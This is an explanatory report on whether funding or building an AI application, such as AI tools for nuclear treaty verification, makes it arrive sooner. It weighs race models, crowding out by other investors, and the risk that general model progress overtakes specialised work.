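# Can a funder or builder make an AI application arrive sooner than it otherwise would?

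## What it means to speed up an AI application

An AI application is a system built on AI for a particular use, such as forecasting, negotiation or checking whether states keep to a treaty. The term covers the AI model, the interface and the people who use the system. Foundations, governments and companies pay for such applications, and some of them do so mainly to get the application sooner, since they expect it to exist one day anyway.

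For example, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI is funding work on nuclear verification. *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (Stanford HAI, 2026) announced a one-year grant of $100,000 for a team led by the engineer Mykel Kochenderfer and the political scientist Amy Zegart. The team will design AI agents, which are models that carry out a chain of steps without a person directing each one. The agents will search multilingual documents, photographs, video and satellite images for signs of nuclear development that breaks international law. The team also plans a benchmark, a standard test of whether the system works reliably.

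If the grant had gone to somebody else, work on related tools would still have continued. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has built its own tool for reviewing video from cameras inside nuclear plants (*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?*, 2026). It cuts the number of events that inspectors must review by hand in a six-month period from 700 to 11, and EU inspectors are now rolling it out. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built image-review tools on general models that handle both pictures and text (*FatCat*, 2026). A team at Argonne National Laboratory tested how well language models identify places in openly published text (*Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*).

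All of these differ from the Stanford tool. The first two deal with surveillance footage, while the Stanford team is looking for illicit purchases and undeclared sites. Argonne's work is closer, but it covers only one step of the job. Some other funding was also available, though not much. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists seven grants of $300,000 to $500,000, all for research, exercises and dialogues about new technologies and nuclear risk, and the foundation calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder in the field. A reasonable guess is that something like the Stanford tool would have arrived without the grant, but later and perhaps in another form. How much later is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the grant had gone elsewhere.

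That unobserved course of events is the *default path*, meaning how the application would have developed without the actor in question. The default path includes whatever other people would have done, so development seldom stops on it. For example, if a second funder would have stepped in after the first declined, the second funder's work is part of the default path.

### From a model to a tool in use

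A funder or builder can try to speed up an AI application at several stages. In a recorded interview, Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, described the path from a model with some underlying capability, to a system that performs well on a task, to an application that people can use, and finally to actual use.

The underlying model is the general-purpose AI model on which the application runs. Developers make it out of learning algorithms, training data and computing power ("compute"). Vaintrob sets algorithms aside because improving them tends to help every application at once, which gives no particular one a head start. But a funder can pay for data that general developers have little reason to gather. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* lists the need for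 large, unbiased datasets among the obstacles to using AI in that field.

Data also includes ways of grading an answer. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that a good test speeds up development because developers can train a system against it automatically and because a published score gives them a target. The Stanford project's benchmark could therefore speed up development even if the project's agents turn out badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, held a workshop with 30 outside experts in January 2025. The workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, recommends that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite imagery.

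The next step is to turn a general model into a system for one task. Developers can do this through post-training, which is further training of an existing model, and through scaffolding, which is the prompts, tools and software around a model that raise its performance without retraining it. The IAEA report compares retrieval-augmented generation, a form of scaffolding, with fine-tuning, a form of post-training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model so that the answer can cite its sources. Fine-tuning trains the model on specialised examples, which according to the report takes a lot of resources and needs regular updates.

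Some AI systems give better answers when they spend more computation on each question, and Forethought expects AI to take over a growing part of research and development. Whoever allocates computation would then largely decide which applications advance. A funder or builder without its own computers can still try to persuade the people who have them.

The last stage has less to do with AI. Someone has to build an interface that suits the user, meet privacy and security requirements, and win the trust of an institution that may have good reasons to be slow. The Joint Research Centre trained its video models quickly on limited data, then tested them at length with the inspectors. According to the IAEA report, the agency's computer systems are limited, its information security is strict, and people must keep control of the findings. An AI tool there is allowed to sort footage but not to recommend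 a conclusion about a state.

Saving time on one of these steps need not save time overall. Suppose an agency's security review of a new tool runs alongside the programming and will end in December regardless. A grant that gets the software finished in June instead of September then doesn't bring the tool into use any sooner. If the review can begin only once the software is finished, the same grant saves the full three months. A funder or builder therefore has to know which step is holding the application up, so Forethought makes the most likely bottleneck the first thing to consider when choosing a method.

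### Putting a number on it

The *counterfactual speed-up* is how much earlier an application reaches a given quality than it would have on its default path. A little notation makes this exact; the notation is this report's own. Let A(t) be the quality of the application at date t on the default path, and B(t) its quality at the same date with the actor's help. The speed-up s(t) is the number that satisfies

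B(t) = A(t + s(t)).

The application is as good today as it would otherwise have become s(t) months from now. If s(t) is zero, the actor has changed nothing. It can also be negative, for example when a well-funded but badly run project occupies the few people who would otherwise have done the job better.

The users care about quality more than about dates. What they gain at date t is B(t) − A(t), and for a small speed-up this is roughly

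A′(t) × s(t),

where A′(t) is the rate at which quality is rising on the default path. Suppose inspectors try a tool on a hundred known cases of illicit nuclear purchasing and count how many it flags, and suppose that by default it would flag 50 in January. If progress is slow, at one further case a month, a three-month speed-up means that the tool flags 53 in January. If progress is fast, at six further cases a month, the same three months mean that it flags 68. The actor has moved the calendar by an equal amount both times, and the users get six times as much out of it in the second.

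Vaintrob illustrates this with a suite of AI tools for negotiating treaties. In a period of rapid progress, getting the next improvement a month early could matter a lot, because that one improvement could be very large.

The approximation is too low when progress is speeding up. If a tool can cross-check 1,000 documents in a single investigation and that number doubles every twelve months, a three-month speed-up adds about 190 documents, but the approximation gives 173. If the number doubles every four months, the same speed-up adds about 680, but the approximation gives only 520.

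Measuring a speed-up in time can exaggerate what the actor achieved. If a tool would improve very slowly by default, a tiny improvement counts as a long speed-up. For example, if the tool would by default flag one more case each year, getting it to flag one more today puts it "a year ahead". Quality is also rarely a single number. A tool that flags more true cases may also raise more false alarms, and an inspector with little time could reasonably prefer the older version.

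### Arriving earlier, staying ahead, doing good

People who argue about whether such work is worthwhile often conflate three questions. The first is whether the application arrives earlier at all, meaning whether s(t) ever rises above zero. The second is how long the *lead* lasts, where the lead is the speed-up that remains at a given date. A tool might be six months ahead of its default path in January, one month ahead by December, and level with it the following spring. The third question is whether the lead does any good while it exists.

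The length of a lead doesn't determine how much it is worth. Suppose the Stanford agents start working when nothing comparable exists, and two months later a new general model can do the same job from a plain written request. The two-month lead would still be worth having if the agents helped analysts find a hidden enrichment plant in that time. If instead the agents stayed ahead in tests for three years but no inspectorate ever adopted them, the lead would be worth very little.

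Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) draws much the same distinctions. An acceleration can pay off because it comes at a crucial time, even if it soon fades, or because it is reasonably persistent and compounds into further progress. Both require the actor to achieve some acceleration, so the effort would be futile if the actor could never gain a lead, but not necessarily if the lead later faded.

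### Where the idea comes from

The idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive predates the current AI boom. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards posed by other technologies. He called this differential technological development. He thought the world probably cannot prevent someone from developing a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and, potentially, in what order. He wanted defences against self-replicating nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it, and vaccines, sensors and protective gear developed before biological weapons.

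If, as Bostrom assumes, nobody can stop a profitable technology because somebody else will build it, then a philanthropist who builds a profitable and *beneficial* one has to expect that somebody else would have built that too. His claim about rate and sequence can still be true, since a technology that is bound to arrive can arrive sooner or later. But the premise suggests that philanthropic money adds least where commercial demand is strongest.

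Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider public in November 2023 with his essay *My techno-optimism*, a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm for faster technology but wanted to steer it. He called his position "d/acc", where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He traced its core to differential technology development and added the political argument that people have less need of a powerful central authority to protect them where defence is easy.

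The objection Buterin later found most compelling was that there may be too little time. As he roughly restates it in his follow-up essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025), society could build all these good things in half a century, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, building them will not be enough, and somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. In response, he discusses legal liability and, in case that proves too weak, a standing capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

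Forethought published its paper and appendices two months later, on 14 March 2025. Both apply the older idea to AI, mainly the half about speeding things up. The paper identifies applications that might help people through existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Some applications, such as forecasting tools, help people understand what is going on. Others, such as automated treaty verification, help them coordinate. The rest target a particular danger, for instance by screening for pandemic pathogens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer acceleration partly because an actor can do it alone, whereas delaying a technology usually takes agreement among many parties. They think perhaps 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk should already be making such applications a focus.

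A recommendation of that size depends on the effort making a difference. The appendices list what might prevent this as "futility dynamics". One view is that someone else would have built the application at about the same time, so the actor's money and staff mostly replace other people's. Another is that general progress in the underlying models will soon make the special work unnecessary or trivially easy to repeat. Forethought thinks both effects are real but often slow and uneven, so an actor can still bring some applications forward by weeks or months, and a few by years.

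## The view that someone else would build it anyway

People who fund useful software tend to notice the same opportunities. If an AI application would clearly be valuable and today's models can support it, companies and investors have reason to build it without a philanthropist's prompting. On this view, a funder or builder who steps in mostly changes who builds the application and has little effect on when it arrives.

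The view can hold even if markets are imperfect. Several ordinary mechanisms each remove part of the speed-up that a funder or builder provides, and together they could remove nearly all of it.

### The best openings are already filled

Investors look for applications that many people would pay for and that a small team could build soon. A funder who wants to do good looks for applications that are useful and feasible. They find many of the same projects, and the investors usually have more money and an earlier start. Forethought lists this first among the dynamics that might leave an actor little scope to speed up an application.

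When a funder finds a promising application that nobody seems to be building, that is a reason for doubt. A company may have tried the idea and found that nobody would use it, or may be building it now and not have announced it.

In the interview with Vaintrob, her colleague Fin Moorhouse made this argument about cybersecurity after she suggested that the world might be under-investing in it. Moorhouse doubted that this was true of AI companies, which he expected to pay billions to protect themselves, and more if that would buy more security. He added that the people who care specifically about existential risk have little influence compared with the whole cybersecurity industry. Vaintrob answered that governments were clearly under-investing and that biotechnology companies were spending less than she would like. But she said she didn't know how things stood inside AI companies, so she did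 not rebut his argument for the customers with the most money.

### One more team in a race

A simple model shows how quickly the speed-up shrinks as a field gets crowded. Suppose n teams work independently on the same application, and each has the same constant rate of success, r per year. A rate of 0.5 means that a team working alone would need two years on average. The chance that one team still hasn't succeeded after t years is e^(−rt), so the chance that none of the n teams has succeeded is e^(−nrt). This is the same formula with nr in place of r, so the expected wait for the first success is

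1/(nr).

One more team reduces the wait to 1/((n + 1)r). The expected time saved is the difference:

1/(nr) − 1/((n + 1)r) = 1/(r n(n + 1)).

With r at 0.5, the formula gives these figures:

| Teams already at work | Expected wait without the actor | Time that one more team saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 6 months | about 5 weeks |
| 9 | about 81 days | about 8 days |

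The same team doing the same work brings the application forward by a year when it has one rival and by about a week when it has nine.

These savings are averages over very different outcomes. With nine rivals, the new team has a one-in-ten chance of finishing first. If it does, it saves the wait for the next team, which averages 81 days. Otherwise it saves nothing. A better team saves more on average, but still only about 20 days if it works at three times the rate of each of its nine rivals.

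Economists call models like this patent races because they usually describe firms competing for a patent. Glenn Loury published an early one in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz followed in 1980.

The formula depends on assumptions that can fail. It treats the teams as independent, but they might all be waiting for the same thing, such as access to an inspectorate's records. Another team then saves no time until the records arrive. The formula also uses a constant success rate, which means that a team's past work doesn't improve its chances, whereas a real newcomer starts behind teams that have been working for two years. Finally, it assumes that rivals don't react. If one of the nine gives up when the newcomer arrives, nine teams remain and no time is saved. If the newcomer's progress persuades another company to join, more time is saved than the formula predicts.

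### When other investors withdraw

A rival might give up because its prospects have got worse. Investors fund an application as long as they expect to earn at least what they could earn elsewhere. A well-funded newcomer lowers that expected return by taking customers from the companies they back, especially if it gives its tool away. Some investors then leave, and the return recovers for those who stay. In the extreme case, total investment ends up where it started. Forethought describes the worry that the market will return the application to its old trajectory unless the actor keeps pushing. Other philanthropists may withdraw simply because somebody has filled the gap they wanted filled.

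Economists call this crowding out, or *displacement*. The displacement coefficient is the amount that others withdraw divided by the amount that the actor adds. If a funder adds $10 million a year to work on an application and others respond by withdrawing $3 million a year, the coefficient is 0.3 and the net addition is $7 million a year. If the coefficient is 1, the funder has added nothing overall. The coefficient can exceed 1 if a subsidised project deters investors who would have spent more than the subsidy. It is negative when the actor's effort draws in more effort from others, which is called *crowding in*. Theory alone can't determine the coefficient, so economists have tried to measure it in studies of research subsidies.

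Investors also need time to react, since they have signed contracts and hired staff. If they take a year, the funder adds the full $10 million in the first year and $7 million in each later year. A funder who wants the application a few months sooner may get it before investors start to withdraw. But the timing can also work against the funder, because an investor who hears in January about a grant programme that starts paying in December can leave eleven months before the new money arrives.

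Displacement is also limited, because others can't withdraw money they were never going to spend. If they would have spent $3 million in total, a $10 million programme adds at least $7 million even if they all withdraw. Full displacement is therefore possible only if others would have spent at least as much as the actor contributes. That is likely for coding assistants and much less likely for software that only nuclear inspectors would use.

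### Where the displaced money goes

The investor who withdraws $3 million will usually spend it on something else. Moorhouse suggested to Vaintrob that an impact-minded investor may push out another investor, who then backs "some random other application". If the first investor's money fully displaces the second's, its real effect is to fund that other application.

This *reallocation* can be better or worse than doing nothing. Say a foundation pays for a tool that finds illicit nuclear purchases, and the investor it displaces backs software that spots faults in power lines instead. The foundation has then produced a modest benefit it didn't intend. If the investor backs software for covert propaganda campaigns, the foundation has helped to fund propaganda.

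Let d be the displacement coefficient, v the good that a dollar does in the application, and w the good that a dollar does where the displaced money ends up. The good done per dollar added is then

(1 − d) × v + d × w.

With d at 0.3, the total is negative only if the displaced money does more than 2.3 times as much harm per dollar as the application does good. With d at 0.9, the total is negative if the harm per dollar is more than a ninth of the good. So the more displacement a funder expects, the more it needs to consider what its competitors would do next.

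Hiring staff for a project also takes them away from other work. Forethought touches on this when it asks whether work on applications could speed up AI in general. A project on automated negotiation might speed up general progress by adding to the hype around AI and attracting investment, but it might also slow progress by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small for applications this far from core AI research. In a small specialist field, though, losing staff can matter a great deal. If only six people know both satellite imagery and export controls well, and a new project hires three of them, the projects they left may stall.

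### Scarce people

Shortages of skilled people weaken the effect of new money even when no investor withdraws. Suppose 100 engineers have the skills to build an application and earn $300,000 a year each, or $30 million in total. A funder adds $10 million a year. If nobody else can do the job, employers bid against one another until pay reaches $400,000, and the same 100 engineers do the same amount of work. If the higher pay draws in ten more engineers, spending still rises by a third, but the amount of work rises by only a tenth.

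It makes more sense to count the displacement coefficient in hours of skilled work than in dollars, because in dollars it would be zero in both cases and would not reveal the problem.

The shortage eases with time, because good pay gives people a reason to retrain. But retraining may take longer than the speed-up the funder hopes for.

### Model developers as competitors

The companies that make AI models also build applications. They can train a model with a particular application in mind, and they know before anyone else what their next model will be able to do. So even if a small builder did nothing, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google might release an application for the same purpose.

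The market for coding tools is a prominent example. In June 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed the AI developer xAI in February, announced a $60 billion all-stock deal for Anysphere, the startup that makes the coding tool Cursor (Shah and Kalia, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. SpaceX has also launched a tool that lets small businesses set up an AI to answer customers' phone calls, but The Information pointed out that firms such as Sierra already sell voice agents widely.

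Vaintrob said in her interview that model companies were doing a decent amount, but not all, of the work of turning models into applications. Her example of work done elsewhere was Cursor, which now belongs to a model company.

Model developers also supply the models that their competitors' applications run on. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), access would end on 12 November, and Cursor would receive no new models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts. It didn't mention competition, but the market research firm IDC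 argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened OpenAI's own Codex.

The cutoff never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed the tool Grok Build, and it now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had meant to withhold. The agreement strengthens protections around the use of the models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed course. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*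 repeats guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product for which it had just paid $60 billion.

The episode supports the futility view less than it first appears to. Constantin notes that even after a cutoff, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices. An independent startup had also built a tool worth $60 billion in a market where the large model developers compete. But an application's builder can evidently lose a major supplier with eleven weeks' notice, for reasons unrelated to the application's quality. SpaceX had its own models and strong bargaining power. A small charity would have neither, so it has good reason to build a tool that can run on several companies' models.

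### The same argument about AI progress in general

AI safety researchers were already using this argument about their own work. They feared that their research had made dangerous AI arrive sooner, and part of their defence was that others would have done the same research anyway.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Critics held that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, and that the more important it became, the more certain it was that other people would have done it anyway. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and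 early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

His reasoning fits the race model. Commercial value attracts rivals, so each contribution matters less just as the technology starts to matter more.

A critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger, crediting RLHF with most of the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and ChatGPT with roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic added that Anthropic was the only other leading company to have set up its own RLHF work in the meantime, and that it had hired many of the same people. Christiano answered that the public had been underestimating language models and would have caught up soon regardless, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment had been moved forward, and by how long. After a long argument, he put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four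 weeks of general AI progress and the critic put it at 8 to 16 weeks, even though both knew the field well and the release had already happened.

The critic also complained that researchers had claimed both that RLHF would have happened anyway and that their own work on it made a difference. Christiano's position was that doing the work early, before RLHF was commercially important, let people start sooner on harder safety problems. That position is coherent, but anyone who excuses a harmful acceleration by saying "others would have done it" must also discount their credit for a beneficial one for the same reason.

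### How sure anyone can be about the default path

A similar dispute arose online after ChatGPT's release, over whether a safety-minded AI company makes the race between companies worse. One participant expected any single company to have little effect in a field with many players. Another replied that people who say "others would have done it anyway" tend to be too certain about what would have happened. Almost nobody besides OpenAI and Anthropic had released systems as capable as theirs, even though the field looked crowded. One more serious competitor can also encourage others to invest. The second participant guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. The first thought this was far too high, since releasing a product some months early doesn't bring later breakthroughs forward by as much.

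In the race model, a funder who is fairly confident that others are already building the application still can't conclude that the expected speed-up is small. Suppose the funder thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that nine other teams are at work and a 20 per cent chance that only one is. Working out the saving in each case and averaging by probability gives about 80 days, nearly all of it from the case with one rival. Putting the expected number of rivals, 7.4, into the formula would wrongly give about 12 days. The funder would have to be about 99 per cent confident that there were nine rivals before the expected saving fell to 12 days.

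Uncertainty about rivals can also lead a funder to overestimate how much time it will save. Companies often keep products secret until launch, so there are probably more rivals than a funder can see. A funder who knows of one other team and assumes there are no more will expect to save a year, but could save a month or less.

### Tools that would be built by default

One online commenter on Forethought's proposal expected companies to build most epistemic tools, which help people work out what is true, and most coordination tools without any special effort. The commenter reasoned that politicians, business leaders and academics would like to know which policies will be popular or which scientific papers will hold up, and that negotiation tools could be valuable in corporate mergers. Extra effort might still speed such tools up somewhat, but the commenter saw the larger opportunity in automating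 research on AI safety and governance, where companies have less incentive. The commenter suggested that perhaps 5 per cent of people in the existential risk field should focus on AI applications, compared with the 30 per cent Forethought proposed.

One author agreed that these tools will eventually have markets and that somebody will build them, but said the aim was always to get them earlier, even if not by much. The author also doubted that the tools would be among the most profitable applications, especially the specialised versions that would help most. The commenter's argument applies to automated safety research as well, because whoever is winning the race to advanced AI has an obvious interest in it.

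The author does not say in the reply how much earlier such tools could arrive. The commenter is probably right about a tool that merger lawyers would buy, because many teams will work on it and one more may save only days. The author's point about specialised versions is stronger, because a company that sells negotiation software for mergers has little reason to train it on how diplomats bargain over warheads. The author pointed out that the commenter had overlooked international negotiation as a source of training data, and the commenter agreed that negotiators' private notes would be very valuable if anyone could get access to them.

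## The view that better models will overtake the work

A funder who picks a neglected application, such as software that helps diplomats negotiate over warheads, may have no rivals and still lose the head start, because a handful of companies keep improving the general models that everybody uses. A model released next year could be good at arms negotiation even if nobody set out to make it so. Such *overtaking* happens when general progress in the underlying models makes application-specific work unnecessary or trivially easy to repeat.

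Moorhouse put the worry to Vaintrob with an analogy from the early days of personal computing. Somebody could have invested heavily in special computer designs for scientific research, and the designs might have worked. But ordinary computers were improving so fast that a scientist who waited five years could have bought the same power cheaply.

Overtaking is in one respect a harder problem than displacement, because it can happen even if no one else is interested in the application. It can therefore affect neglected applications too, where a philanthropist would otherwise have the most to add.

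Better models can overtake the work in three ways. A new model may do the task without special help. It may still need help, but not the kind the existing tools give. Or AI may automate so much of software development that anyone can rebuild the tools in an afternoon.

### The next model does the task unaided

Suppose a team spends a year writing rules, prompts and checks so that a model can read a draft treaty and list the concessions each side might accept. Then a new model produces an equally good list from a one-line request. The team's rules now add nothing and may even hinder the new model. Forethought cites machine translation as a real example, because deep learning (the training of large neural networks) made earlier generations of translation tools obsolete.

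People who expect this to keep happening usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

His first case is chess, where most researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. They were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants to a competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation, and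 deep learning has since improved on those methods with even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and other features the researchers had chosen, and modern neural networks have replaced nearly all of that work.

Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers work as if they will always have the amount they have now, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Adding knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, while general methods keep improving with each new generation of computers. The added knowledge can also make a system too complicated to use extra computing power well.

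Sutton was writing about research methods, so his lesson applies to products only by analogy. The analogy is close for scaffolding, which often consists of human ideas about how a model should do a task. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested such scaffolding on machine learning engineering, where an AI agent has 24 hours to build a solution to a data science competition. It compared four published systems, some of which run teams of agents, with a single plain session in which the model could edit files and run code. The model, hardware and time limit were the same for all. With the model GLM 5.2, the plain session earned a medal in 62.5 per cent of the competitions, and the best of the four published systems did so in 47.1 per cent.

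With a smaller model, Gemma 4, one of the elaborate systems came out ahead on average, though the gap was within the margin of error. This is the pattern to expect from Sutton's lesson. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that developers now train their models to do the planning and debugging that scaffolding used to handle. Some of the elaborate systems did keep one advantage, much lower model costs. The plain session's model use cost about six times as much as one competitor's, though in both cases the hardware cost more than the model.

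Machine learning engineering is close to what AI companies train their models for, so better models should overtake specialized work early in that field. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that specialized procedures still helped on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Procedures written for the benchmark raised scores even with GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. Stronger models may eventually write such procedures themselves.

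### Objections to the bitter lesson

Sutton acknowledges that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", which is what a funder who wants an application six months sooner needs. He also says that statistical methods took over language processing "gradually over decades". So his essay gives a reason to expect that specialised work will eventually lose its value, but no estimate of how soon.

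A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to a different place. Image recognition was one of deep learning's most celebrated successes, but people had designed the networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture, chosen how to train them, and labelled the examples they learned from. Brooks thought it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work. He also wanted to count the full cost of computing, and doubted that the trend could continue, since Moore's law was slowing down and training was already too expensive for most universities. AI companies have kept paying for ever larger training runs, so his doubts about the trend look weaker now than his point about human work. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) similarly argues that the slogan "scale is all you need" misreads Sutton, and that scale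 is necessary but can't explain recent progress by itself.

Another reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), accepts the lesson but distinguishes knowing about a subject from concentrating on it. As computing power grows, builders will need to know less about proteins to make a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. If that's right, the treaty team's hand-written rules may soon be useless, while a model trained specifically on negotiations could keep an advantage for longer.

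The amount of data also matters. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) presents a formal model in which understanding how a subject works makes up for scarce data and loses its value once data are abundant. An experienced analyst's knowledge of hidden enrichment plants should therefore stay useful for longer than expertise in customer complaints, because there are far fewer hidden plants to learn from.

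Sutton also treats his lesson as an empirical observation rather than a law. In a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said it was about one period of 70 years and needn't hold for the next 70. He was also unsure whether large language models are an example of it. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they are partly a way of putting human knowledge into a machine. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. If he is right, the models that overtake today's applications will themselves be overtaken, and anything people have built around language models may have to be rebuilt.

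### The work no longer fits

Smaller changes can also make a piece of work obsolete. Scaffolding makes up for a particular model's weaknesses, and the next model has different ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from the company's own products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of room for text, so engineers added software that cleared the text and let the model start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't stop early, so the fix became "dead weight".

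The other case did more harm. Anthropic had kept each agent's control software and working files in one sealed-off container because earlier models couldn't manage several workspaces. Once later models could, the single container held them back, because the agent lost all its work when the container failed. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) therefore treats deciding what to remove from the scaffolding as part of the job.

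Anthropic's remedy was to split the system into parts with simple, stable connections between them, so that engineers can replace the model or the scaffolding without changing the rest. Operating systems have long worked this way. A program uses the same command to read a file from a 1970s disk pack as from a modern drive. Anthropic has a reason to praise the design because it sells the resulting service, but the principle has worked well elsewhere.

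Some kinds of scaffolding also seem to transfer between models better than others. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment in which an automated process developed scaffolding for fixing software bugs. Better tools raised the score by 3.3 percentage points and a long-term memory raised it by 5.6, but new wording in the model's standing instructions lowered it by 2.3. The finished scaffolding then worked with four families of models. *Harness Engineering* treats this as suggestive evidence that software structure is more portable than prompt wording. However, working with existing models is an easier test than working with future ones.

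### The same work becomes cheap to repeat

Even if no future model can do the task from a one-line request, AI may make the missing software very cheap to write. Say a foundation spends $2 million and 18 months on its negotiation tool. If AI agents can later design, program and test such software, a latecomer might get an equally good tool in a week for a few thousand dollars. The foundation's tool would still work with the newest models, but having built it early would no longer give anyone much of an advantage.

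Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects something like this for tools that help people work out what is true. Two years before it was written, the main obstacle was model quality. By the time of writing, many useful tools were possible, and the main obstacle was that nobody had put in the effort to develop them. The paper expects that as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong versions quickly.

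However cheap development becomes, somebody still has to want a specific tool enough to spend money on it. A general model that negotiates well will help diplomats who never asked for a negotiation tool, but an application that nobody else cares about could go unbuilt for some time after the cost has collapsed. Lower costs do reduce the number of interested people needed, though. Three officials in a foreign ministry who wanted a tool couldn't raise $2 million, but they could probably find a few thousand.

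How easily AI agents can replicate the work also depends on whether they can tell good work from bad. Forethought attributes part of coding agents' success to how easy it is to check whether code works. Forecasts are fairly easy to check too. It is much harder to check whether an explanation has made a question clearer or only made the reader feel better about it, so automated development of applications that explain things may stall or, worse, produce something persuasive but wrong.

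### When waiting is faster

Moorhouse's analogy has an exact counterpart in a half-joking calculation. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) asked when a scientist should start a long computation right away and when it would be better to wait and buy a faster computer. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and they assumed that the scientist buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done.

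Let T be the doubling time in months, and let L be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today. A scientist who waits x months gets a computer 2^(x/T) times as fast, and so finishes at month

x + L × 2^(−x/T).

Waiting a month costs a month, but it also shortens the job. At the beginning it shortens the job at a rate of L × ln 2 / T months for each month of waiting, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Waiting therefore pays if this rate is greater than one, which means if

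L > T / ln 2.

With T at 18, the threshold is 26 months. Anyone with a shorter job should start at once. For a longer job, the best wait is

(T / ln 2) × ln(L × ln 2 / T),

and the job itself then takes exactly T / ln 2 months on the new computer. For example, someone whose job would take 41.2 months today should take a year off and then compute for 26 months, which saves a little over three months. Gottbrath and colleagues found it reassuring that a threshold exists at all, because otherwise it would always pay to wait and nobody would get anything done.

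The same reasoning applies to an AI application if better models speed up the team's work. Suppose the team's speed doubles every four months. This rate is an illustration, not a measurement, and a model's test scores can improve much faster than the pace of a whole project. The doubling would also stop eventually. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same calculation for scientific simulations, warns that even Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

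With T at 4 months, the threshold drops from 26 months to 5.8. A team that can't change models partway should still start a five-month project today, but it would finish a twelve-month project sooner by waiting. The best wait is 4.2 months, and the team then finishes at month 10 instead of month 12.

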